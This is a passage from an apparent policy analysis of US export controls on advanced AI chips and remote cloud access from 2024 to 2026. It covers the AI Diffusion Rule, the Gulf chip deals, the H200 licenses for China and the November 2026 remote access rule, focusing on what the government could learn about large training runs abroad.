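National operators would still have had to name American developers among their customers. But with the description of use removed, the list would not have shown that one of them was using 32,500 chips. The technology control plan in the application could still have revealed a deal already in place when the operator applied.

Operators also had to keep their compliance records for five years and give them to BIS on request. The logs of customers' usage might have revealed a large training run, but BIS would first have needed a reason to look.

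### Training runs by American developers

The rule had no general requirement to report American customers, and it did not require operators to state how many operations a customer's training run would use. The United States was one of the listed countries, and the limits on who could train large models were meant to keep out companies from outside those countries. An operator in Norway that had signed the certificate would have had to find out where its customer was based, but if the customer was an American company renting from the United States, the operator could have allowed the training run without telling anyone. Under the cloud rule that BIS proposed in January 2024, the check would also have ended once the customer turned out to be American.

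Outside the listed countries, BIS limited training by location as well as by customer. Paragraph 7 of Supplement No. 10 barred approved operators from training a model above the threshold, "in whole or in part", at a site outside the listed countries unless BIS authorized it. This restriction applied regardless of the customer's nationality.

It is debatable whether an operator "trains" a model when it only rents out the chips. Paragraph 7 mentions renting separately, and only in connection with customers from outside the listed countries. An operator in Abu Dhabi could have argued that its American customer was doing the training, so the limit on location did not apply. BIS probably would have disagreed, because in its explanation of red flag 28, discussed below, it described a cloud company as training a model for its customer. BIS also wrote that it wanted the clusters for the most advanced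 models to be in places with a low risk of diversion, and renting out a cluster does not lower that risk.

The argument would have failed anyway for an operator based outside the listed countries. Paragraph 8 allowed approved operators to store weights above the threshold only in listed countries, or at sites elsewhere that a company from a listed country owned or operated. So an Emirati company could not have kept the American developer's finished weights in its own data center in Abu Dhabi.

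The consequences for a training run of 10^26 operations by an American developer can be set out by type of operator, assuming that the model is closed and better than any published one:

| Foreign operator and site | Could the run go ahead? | What BIS would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian company in Norway, using the license exception | Yes | The operator's certificate, without customer names |
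| Norwegian company in Norway, with universal approval | Yes | Counts of chips, without customer names |
| Norwegian company in Brazil, with universal approval | Probably only with BIS's permission | A request for permission |
| Emirati company in Norway, with national approval | Yes | The developer's name, within the next six-monthly list |
| Emirati company in Abu Dhabi, with national approval | Only with BIS's permission | A request for permission, and the developer's name |

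In the Brazilian and Abu Dhabi cases, BIS could have learned of an American developer's training run before it began, through a request to lift the rule's limit on where companies could train. This advance notice was a side effect of the limit, but it was the closest the rule came to the kind of report on American developers that the earlier cloud proposal left out. BIS could have attached conditions to its consent, such as tests of the model during training, though nothing in the rule suggests that it planned to.

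The limit would also have required operators to watch their customers. Operators had to monitor compliance continuously and tell BIS if they failed to meet any requirement, so an operator in Brazil would have needed some idea of whether a customer was approaching 10^26 operations. BIS gave no method for checking this, so the operator would probably have had to ask the customer.

### Red flag 28

BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or red flags, to help exporters recognize suspicious transactions. An exporter that encounters one must look into it, and if it cannot resolve the concern, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a license. The AI Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, for cloud companies.

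BIS worried about an American cloud company training a large model in the United States for a foreign company's American subsidiary. Giving the finished weights to the subsidiary is not an export, since they stay in the country. But the subsidiary could then send them to its parent without the required license, and the cloud company might have aided that violation. If the model was above the threshold and the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries, the cloud company was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the cloud company had to apply for a license or tell the customer to apply for one.

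BIS's explanation dealt with cloud companies in the United States, but the red flag's text did not mention the companies' location. The red flag also covered any customer from outside the listed countries, whether or not that customer had an American subsidiary.

Red flag 28 shows that BIS thought a cloud company could reasonably recognize when a customer was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and could ask what would happen to the model afterwards. The red flag did not produce regular reports, so BIS would have learned of a training run only if somebody applied for a license.

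An ordinary American developer would not have triggered the warning. BIS did encourage cloud companies to check whether their domestic customers' model weights would be exported to a country that required a license. But this advice concerned exports, so a developer that kept its model in the United States had nothing to disclose.

### How chip factories came to screen chip designers

In a separate rule the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) required chip factories to check the companies whose designs they manufacture. The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and factories had to comply from January 31. It concerned a different industry, but it is a working example of using export controls to require screening, and it covered foreign companies.

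A foundry such as TSMC makes chips that other companies have designed. Whether it needs a license to deliver them depends partly on how powerful the chips are, and foundries had relied heavily on designers for that information. BIS had found that Chinese companies used intermediaries and shell companies to order chips they could not legally buy. A designer could understate a chip's performance, and its contract might prevent the foundry from examining the design closely. Under an earlier red flag, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and a certain type of fast memory. BIS concluded that some chips with fewer transistors were also powerful enough to need a license, and that a customer could order a chip just below the threshold and have another company assemble it into something more powerful.

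BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Foundries and chip packaging companies had to treat certain advanced chips as restricted for every destination unless one of three exceptions applied. These exceptions relied on designers or packaging companies that the government had reason to trust. Designers could apply to join an approved list, and the End-User Review Committee decided who was admitted, as it does for data centers. Packaging companies had a separate list.

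Designers that were not yet on the approved list could qualify temporarily as "authorized". They had to be headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, and could not have an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. They also had to agree to give the foundry specified information, which the foundry had to report to BIS. From April 13, 2026, a designer also had to have applied to join the list, and its temporary status would end 180 days after it applied.

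To learn about training runs abroad, BIS would need an arrangement much like this one. A foreign foundry collects information from its customers and passes it to the US government because it cannot freely ship its product otherwise. Customers that refuse to cooperate make the foundry's work harder, so it has a commercial reason to insist. An American company's chip design was subject to the same starting assumption as anyone else's. The designer's nationality could help it qualify but did not exempt it from the system.

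A foundry can need a license for each delivery of chips, but BIS had long held that renting out computing was not an export. To make data centers screen their customers, it would therefore have to attach that duty to the chips they receive. The foundry rule also required manufacturers to check facts about a physical object, such as the number of transistors, which are easier for an outsider to measure than facts about a training run.

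### The dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule

Most criticism was about the caps and the division of countries. Nvidia argued in a statement on January 13, 2025 that the rule would weaken American companies without improving security, because it covered technology already common in gaming computers. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, had warned before publication that it would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in February that friendly countries facing limits, such as Switzerland, Poland and Israel, might turn to China for their AI infrastructure.

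Nvidia's point about gaming computers was weaker than it seemed, because BIS had widened an existing exception to let exporters send chips not designed or marketed for data centers to any country outside the bottom tier. The license requirement therefore mainly affected data center chips like the H100.

The European Commission objected that the rule treated EU members differently, since only ten of the 27 were on the list. A German operator under the license exception could not have rented its chips to a Polish developer for a very large training run without U.S. government approval, even though both were in the EU's single market. BIS offered countries like Poland a larger quota in return for government assurances, but not equal treatment.

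In the rule's introduction, BIS wrote that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It argued that a worldwide requirement would show the government where chips were and who was using them. It said buyers in the middle tier could still develop less advanced models, and people everywhere could use the most advanced ones over the internet. BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, which was one reason for the exceptions. It expected only about 800 additional submissions from companies, an estimate that assumes most trade would qualify for the exceptions with little paperwork.

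Much of the disagreement depends on whether buyers in the middle tier had another source of comparable chips. If they did, strict limits could push them toward it, and U.S. suppliers would lose the sales while BIS lost its influence over the buyers' data centers. Without another source, many buyers would probably have accepted the terms.

BIS wrote that the country caps would also encourage operators to meet the conditions for advance approval, a purpose critics tended to overlook. An operator that could buy 300,000 chips without approval would have had little reason to hire an American-accredited assessor, vet its engineers or give BIS a list of its customers. BIS could have dropped the caps and kept the security standards by writing the standards into every license, but it would have had to keep the license requirement, the part of the rule that partner governments had most reason to resent.

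## May 2025 to October 2026: withdrawal, individual licenses and government deals

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS gave two main reasons, saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not specifically criticize the security standards or the customer lists.

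Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would issue a regulation formally rescinding the rule and later issue a replacement, but gave no date for either.

### An unenforced rule that stayed in the regulations

BIS could not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule by press release, so the rule stayed in the EAR until November 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in 2025 that the relevant provisions had not changed, but thought the announcement appeared to restore the earlier EAR for compliance purposes. An exporter sending 10,000 H100s to a Polish company that summer, for example, would still have needed a license under the published regulations. Without one, the exporter would have been relying on BIS's word that the agency would not enforce them.

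That was workable for requirements the rule had created, such as the country quotas, but it was harder to know what to do about older requirements the rule had moved or restated. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity, from May 2025 onwards, about the parts of the rule that had codified or reinforced BIS's earlier guidance. A year later, officials in Washington were arguing about one of the moved requirements, a restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

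The effect on customer screening depended on the country. An operator in Poland or Brazil could again buy chips without BIS's permission or conditions. An operator in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia still needed permission under the October 2023 rules. The clause on nationally approved operators' customer lists also stayed in the regulations, but there were apparently no approved operators for it to apply to.

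### When training a model for a Chinese customer needed a license

BIS published guidance on the same day about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the use of American chips for Chinese AI models, and ways to prevent diversion. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains how training a model for a Chinese customer could itself require a license under "catch-all" controls. These controls depend on how an item will be used and can apply even in countries where the item normally needs no license.

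BIS described three situations:

- A company supplies chips to a data center operator, knowing that the operator will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.
- An operator already has the chips, and their use changes to training models for such a company. This can count as an in-country transfer even if the chips never move.
- A US person provides support or services, knowing that the work may assist such training.

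In each situation, the license requirement also depended on knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a model to recommend clothes for a Chinese retailer would not have needed a license on these grounds. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind", or try to avoid the requirement by refusing to look. But an operator can rarely tell from a training run what a general-purpose model will eventually be used for, so many could have truthfully said that they did not know.

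BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if they had broken no rule. This may have been the more serious threat for a foreign operator, because a listing can cut a company off from American chips and BIS would not have to prove what the operator knew about its customer.

BIS described the policy statement as an update to its earlier advisory opinions, which had treated renting computing power as outside the EAR. It argued that a change in how chips are used after delivery can be a transfer that needs a license, but it did not call renting itself an export. This gives BIS grounds to act years after an operator has received its chips, which matters for any attempt to regulate training runs abroad.

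BIS applied the argument only to training for companies from Macau and the D:5 countries. None of the three situations would have covered an American developer that trained its own model on the same chips, whatever the model's size or abilities.

### Checks before supplying a data center

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 new red flags for companies that sell the chips. Several concern buyers that may be fronts, such as a company with almost no online presence, or one that has a residential address and orders far more chips than a person could use. Others include a data center that cannot show it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, and a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

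BIS then recommended checks for new customers and cloud providers, especially outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. It said sellers should find out when the company was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. They should also ask for a signed certification of the end user and end use, and a written statement from the data center that the end user is authorized to operate there. BIS also called it a best practice to visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the statements.

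Under the guidance, data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips "merit additional scrutiny", because they could provide enough computing to train models for companies from countries of concern. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run roughly 7,800 H100s, not counting cooling. The 32,500 chips in the earlier example would need about 41 megawatts. A supplier that followed the guidance would therefore have looked closely at that data center, but for Chinese users.

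BIS said a cloud provider should also attest that it is not providing access to the chips to train models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This is much broader than the license requirement, since it covers the Chinese retailer's clothing model as well as a military one. BIS also wanted buyers to pass the EAR's requirements on to their own customers. The guidance was only advice, but a company that ignored a red flag would have found it harder to claim later that it had not known about a violation.

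To sign the attestation, the operator in the example would need to know where each customer was headquartered. Once it found that the developer was American, it would not need to ask anything more. The seller might learn the developer's name, because BIS suggested that sellers ask for the name and address of any known end user other than the buyer. But the guidance did not tell the seller or the operator to report American customers to BIS, and BIS would probably have seen the companies' records only in an investigation.

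### Chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Two days after BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would start with a 1-gigawatt data center, eventually reach 5 gigawatts, and be the largest such site outside the United States.

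The press release is not quite consistent about who would run the campus. It says that G42 would build the campus, which would operate "in partnership with several US companies", but it also quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that American companies would operate the data centers. In a post on X reported by The National (2025), Lutnick went further, writing that the United States would authorize data centers with advanced chips "in the UAE or abroad" only if they worked with operators and cloud providers approved by the US government. The examples were Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud company, AWS.

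The computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and the two governments would work together on "Know-Your-Customer protocols" to control access. The Commerce Department did not publish these protocols, so it is unclear whether they covered only the companies that rent directly from the campus or also those companies' customers. If an American developer rented computers in Abu Dhabi from Microsoft, for example, the campus operator might know only that Microsoft was using them.

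Having an American tenant was part of the safeguard in this arrangement. Most of the companies that Lutnick named train large models, and the US government would have approved them as operators or cloud providers, so it would have known that they might be training models in Abu Dhabi. There is no public evidence that it asked for the size or timing of their training runs.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach could easily deal with diversion to China, and that AI hardware is too large to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase. This argument applies to smuggled chips but not to remote use, because counting a data center's servers would not reveal who was renting them.

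In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said it wanted the UAE deal and others like it to keep partner countries from becoming independent centers of frontier AI development. It also warned that China might exploit its historic ties to the UAE to gain access to American computing, and that even data centers owned by American companies would need protection. The committee treated American developers as companies whose lead the government should preserve.

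Microsoft was one of the first companies to receive licenses for the UAE. Microsoft says it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there under licenses from the Biden administration, which came with cybersecurity and national security conditions. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more, based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000. If Microsoft counted equivalents by computing speed, its licenses together covered about 410 million TPP, or 80% of what the training run in the earlier example would need.

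Microsoft did not publish the conditions. A Microsoft executive predicted in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) that the company's work on cybersecurity and physical security would help other American companies, and possibly G42, get licenses too.

G42 received its own approval in November 2025, as did Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Reuters put the value of 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion, in a report carried by the American radio station KFGO.

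A GB300 can perform roughly 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 35,000 of them would complete about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Either company could therefore host the training run in the example on about 13,000 chips and still have most of its allowance left. An American customer of this size was a real possibility because Humain already had plans with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

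These two approvals come closest to the example because the companies receiving the chips are foreign. The Commerce Department wrote that both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance. It did not say what the companies had to report, how often or about whom. BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements," so it may not have settled them all. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy paper that favors more AI partnerships with the Gulf, raised the idea of making the requirements public.

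BIS may have reused its October 2024 reporting clause, which would require G42 and Humain to name every customer and describe how each one uses the computers. It may instead have asked only about users from China, or only for an inventory of chips. The public record does not show whether either company has to tell BIS about American customers.

### The customer terms for chip sales to China

BIS published its most detailed customer-screening terms of this period in a rule on sales to China itself, effective January 15, 2026. President Trump had announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow H200 shipments to approved Chinese customers, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

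BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opens case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that the total TPP of a given chip shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States. An exporter that does not provide the certifications, or commit to providing them before shipment, faces a presumption of denial.

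The change applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Exports to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere still face the presumption of denial, so a Chinese company might get H200s licensed for a site in Shanghai but probably not for one in Malaysia.

Several of the terms concern remote users of the chips. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and send it to BIS. Those procedures must prevent remote access by military and military-intelligence users, weapons programs, and organizations on the Entity List or under certain sanctions.

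The exporter must also give BIS a list of the "intended" remote users of any cloud service running on the chips who are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer offers a cloud service, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. There is also a restriction on moving the weights of models trained on the chips.

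An American developer renting the chips would be in a different position under each term:

| Term in the January 2026 rule | Users it concerns | An American developer working from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer procedures | Military, weapons-related and listed users | The buyer checks it, but BIS receives no name |
| List of remote users | Users located in, or tied by ownership to, the eight places | Not on the list, unless its ultimate parent is from one of them |
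| Access to trained algorithms | Military, weapons-related and listed users | No effect |
| Transfer of model weights | Any end user not disclosed on the license | May need disclosure or BIS's permission |

The list covers users located in China regardless of who owns them, including an American company's office in Beijing. A developer working from San Francisco does not have to be listed.

The restriction on weights is broader than the others. A Chinese operator may not transfer weights trained on the chips "to any end user not previously disclosed on the license" or without BIS's authorization. The clause does not exempt Americans, so if an American developer trained a model in the operator's data center and wanted to take the weights home, the operator might need to have disclosed the developer to BIS first. The operator could argue that it was not transferring anything because the developer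 was only downloading its own model. BIS has not explained how the clause applies to that case, though few American developers would choose to train an important model in China.

The clause is still useful as a precedent. BIS was no longer enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, but here it restricted weights through the terms for a chip license. The restriction covers weights that the customer creates after the chips arrive and that may never have been in the United States. BIS could use similar wording for a data center in another country, as long as the chips needed a license to go there.

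The terms have gaps as a way of monitoring training runs. The exporter provides the list of remote users with its application, and the rule sets no date for updating it. The list does not have to include how much computing power each user will have or what they will use it for. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but did not say how it would check a cloud company's customers inside China.

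BIS expected 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate can hardly include much time for listing and checking the customers of a large Chinese cloud company.

### Licenses, negotiations and a few months of sales

Nvidia and the US government disagreed over the customer-screening terms before any chips shipped. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) relays a Reuters report from February 4 that the government was willing to let ByteDance, TikTok's owner, buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the know-your-customer requirement as drafted. The government wanted the requirement in order to keep China's military from using the chips.

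Nvidia was also negotiating other terms. It had good reason to be cautious about this one, because the rule makes the exporter vouch for what happens inside its customer's data center. If ByteDance's screening failed, Nvidia might have had to explain to BIS why it had certified the arrangement. The negotiation shows that the seller may object to a condition even when the foreign operator wants the chips.

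On February 24, 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200 chips to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

By mid-May the Commerce Department had licensed sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, but none had received any. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had told Chinese technology companies to wait.

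TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect 25% of the revenue, since American law does not allow a direct fee on exports. This route gave China a reason to refuse the chips, because Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with them or add hidden vulnerabilities on the way.

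The first deliveries came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that they went to ByteDance and Tencent. According to James, each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, more than the figure reported in May, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export controls, so the January rule would still cover chips kept there.

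Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

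The licenses are not public, so it is hard to know how the screening terms worked. Nvidia may have won changes to the know-your-customer requirement after February. Exporters presumably gave BIS the required lists of remote users, since an application without the certifications would have faced a presumption of denial. Neither BIS nor Nvidia has described the contents of those lists. The sales lasted only a few months, and BIS has published no results from any checks.

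### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

The uncertainty over the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule became a public problem on May 29, 2026, when an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the memo alleged that the administration's enforcement decisions had left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced American chips. Chinese companies had set up subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and some of these had bought chips assuming they needed no license.

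BIS responded two days later, on Sunday, with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirms that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company is located. Exporters therefore needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not an unrelated Malaysian company.

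BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023 as a control on particular end users. The confusion arose because the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into the section containing the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older restriction still applied. BIS answered that its non-enforcement covered only the new requirement, and only for buyers without a parent or headquarters in those countries.

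In a follow-up on June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) adds that the same restriction applies to servers and other products containing the chips. Administration officials still disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap, according to Tech Times, citing Bloomberg.

BIS allowed "bona fide" data center operators whose activities otherwise complied with the EAR to keep using and servicing chips already in place "until further notice". The law firm Hogan Lovells reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. BIS may have wanted to avoid shutting down working data centers over a requirement that its own announcement had made confusing. The decision also suggests that conditions could be hard to enforce after delivery, because switching off installed chips would also hurt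 customers who had done nothing wrong.

The statement was about companies that receive chips. It did not require operators to identify their customers, and it did not mention a Malaysian operator that bought chips for itself and rented them to a Chinese company. BIS addressed that arrangement in November 2026. An American developer could have rented from the same operator without anyone having to tell BIS.

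### Bills in Congress and a withdrawn draft

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over rented computing by extending the Export Control Reform Act to remote access. BIS could then require a license when a foreign person uses controlled technology over the internet. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it seems not to have become law.

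The bill would largely settle whether export controls can apply to renting computers, a question BIS's 2009 opinion raised, but only for foreign users. It would not cover an American developer using chips in Norway, for much the same reason that the January 2024 cloud proposal did not cover American customers.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would require that, before export, advanced chips have some means of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had gone to an unauthorized place or user. The bill appears not to have become law. Location checks could help BIS confirm that an operator still had the 32,500 chips it had declared, but would not show whether an American developer was using them, or for what. The bill would not make operators report American customers.

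The Commerce Department meanwhile worked on a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. In early March 2026, news organizations described a draft that would again have required permission to export AI chips to almost every country. Small orders would have received a simple review, while buyers of larger clusters might have had to accept visits from US officials. The host government might have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI if exports exceeded about 200,000 GB300s in one country. The department withdrew the draft later that month.

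A worldwide license requirement would have restored BIS's bargaining power in countries such as Poland and Norway. The operator in the earlier example would have needed about 13,000 GB300s, enough to face more than the simplest review. BIS could have used that review to ask about an American developer's training run, though nothing in the press accounts suggests it planned to. The rules BIS issued in November 2026 still left most of the world without a license requirement.

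## November 2026: license requirements for data centers that serve Chinese companies

By mid-2026 a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to receive advanced AI chips, but it could usually rent the same chips from a Malaysian operator without one. BIS closed much of that gap with the remote access rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026.

The rule created two license requirements. The first applies worldwide to chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, in practice mostly Chinese companies. The second covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American. Companies therefore have to find out where their customers are based, but foreign operators do not have to send BIS a customer list.

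The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS still has to interpret the rule and decide the license applications.

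The license requirements are in an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a regulation into effect before taking comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice and comment.

### When a data center's customers trigger a license

The worldwide requirement is in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use the chips while providing a "significant" volume of computing power to or for these companies. The same applies to servers containing the chips and to related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that reexporters cannot rely on the EAR's usual allowance for foreign-made products with only a small share of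 American content.

As in the January 2024 cloud proposal, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a server maker that suspects its buyer works for Chinese developers cannot protect itself by not asking. If it asks, gets a believable but false answer, and has no other warning signs, it probably does not have knowledge.

This test is much easier for BIS to apply than the one in its May 2025 policy statement, which depended on knowing a model's eventual purpose. Under § 744.24, suppliers and operators need to know only where the customer and its ultimate parent are based and how much computing power the customer will get. An operator can normally find out both before signing a contract.

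The new control also covers running models, not only training them. BIS wrote that it wanted to keep Chinese companies from using chips on a scale suited to "training or running" advanced models, so the control also applies to a Chinese company that rents chips to answer its users' questions.

An operator cannot avoid the requirement by renting to an intermediary, because BIS included "direct or indirect" access. Suppose a Norwegian operator leases its whole data center to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents most of it to a developer in Beijing. The operator indirectly supplies the Chinese developer, even though its only customer is Singaporean. BIS's October 2024 data center program did not explicitly require operators to look past an intermediary.

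BIS will review license applications case by case. In January 2026 it kept a presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' own sites outside China, so a Chinese company may find it easier to rent chips abroad than to own them there. Case-by-case review also lets BIS approve an operator with conditions.

Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has materially narrowed, but not entirely overturned, the position it took in its 2009 and 2014 opinions. BIS regulates the delivery of the chips or a later change in their use, and the rental determines whether either one needs a license.

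The license requirement gives BIS influence in countries where chips otherwise need no license. A Norwegian operator can buy 32,500 H100s for European and American customers without asking BIS, but it needs permission to serve a large Chinese customer with them.

### The threshold of 12 million TPP

BIS set the threshold for a significant volume at more than 12 million TPP in total. At about 15,800 TPP per chip,

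12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

These chips would fit in 95 eight-chip servers that together draw a little under 1 megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS advised sellers to look more closely at data centers that could run 10 megawatts of such servers.

The training run in the earlier example needed about 510 million TPP, more than 42 times the threshold. If chips again average 40% of their peak speed, a cluster at the threshold completes about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would take more than ten years to reach 10^26. BIS thus requires a license for a Chinese customer at a scale far below the one at which President Biden's 2023 order would have made a developer report a training run.

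That is low, but some capable models have needed little more. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations for the main training of V3, its December 2024 model. A cluster at the threshold could perform that many operations in about four months.

TPP measures the size of a cluster, not how long someone uses it. On the face of it, a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 all year does not, even though the second company does far more computing.

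It also matters whether an operator must add up the computing power that all its Chinese customers use. If five unrelated companies each rent 200 H100s, none reaches 12 million TPP, but together they use almost 16 million. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "companies", while its explanation of § 744.24 refers to computing power for "an entity", so a cautious operator would use the combined total.

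The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster explains are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Otherwise, an operator could stay below the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several nearby buildings. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count those sites together, and to consider keeping computers for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

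A Chinese developer could still rent from many unrelated operators. It would need at least 43 separate data centers to assemble the computing power in the example while staying within the threshold at each one. Training one model across that many sites would be slow and difficult, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. If the developer connected the sites well enough to try, BIS might argue that they had become linked, but each operator would see only its own part. Running many copies of a finished model would be easier, because the copies hardly need to communicate.

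### Customers who arrive after the chips

A data center's customers can change after it receives its chips, so BIS requires a license when a data center that already has the chips starts to provide a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer has to obtain the license.

For example, a Malaysian operator might have bought 5,000 H100s in 2024, when it needed no license, and used them to serve customers in Kuala Lumpur. If it agrees in 2027 to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba, it needs a license for the change of use, even though the chips haven't moved. It would also need one if it had bought the chips second-hand. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies whether or not the company that now has the chips took part in the original sale.

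BIS argued in May 2025 that a change in how an operator uses its chips can be an in-country transfer. It later made that argument a regulation with a numerical limit, § 744.24. An operator now has to monitor its Chinese customers' total use for as long as it has the chips, because an existing customer can cross the threshold by expanding.

Operators that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale before BIS published the rule have 90 days from November 19 (until February 17, 2027) to obtain a license if they want to continue. An operator that applies before the deadline may still miss it if BIS is slow to decide.

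An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". The phrase suggests that BIS would mainly withhold further chips, which would worry a growing operator more than one that has finished buying. Morrison Foerster also calls "contestable" several of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Many operators had relied on BIS's own view that the EAR did not cover renting out computing power, and they would probably resist any suggestion that they had needed licenses all along.

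For chips already on their way when the rule took effect, BIS allowed a separate 30-day period, subject to conditions.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

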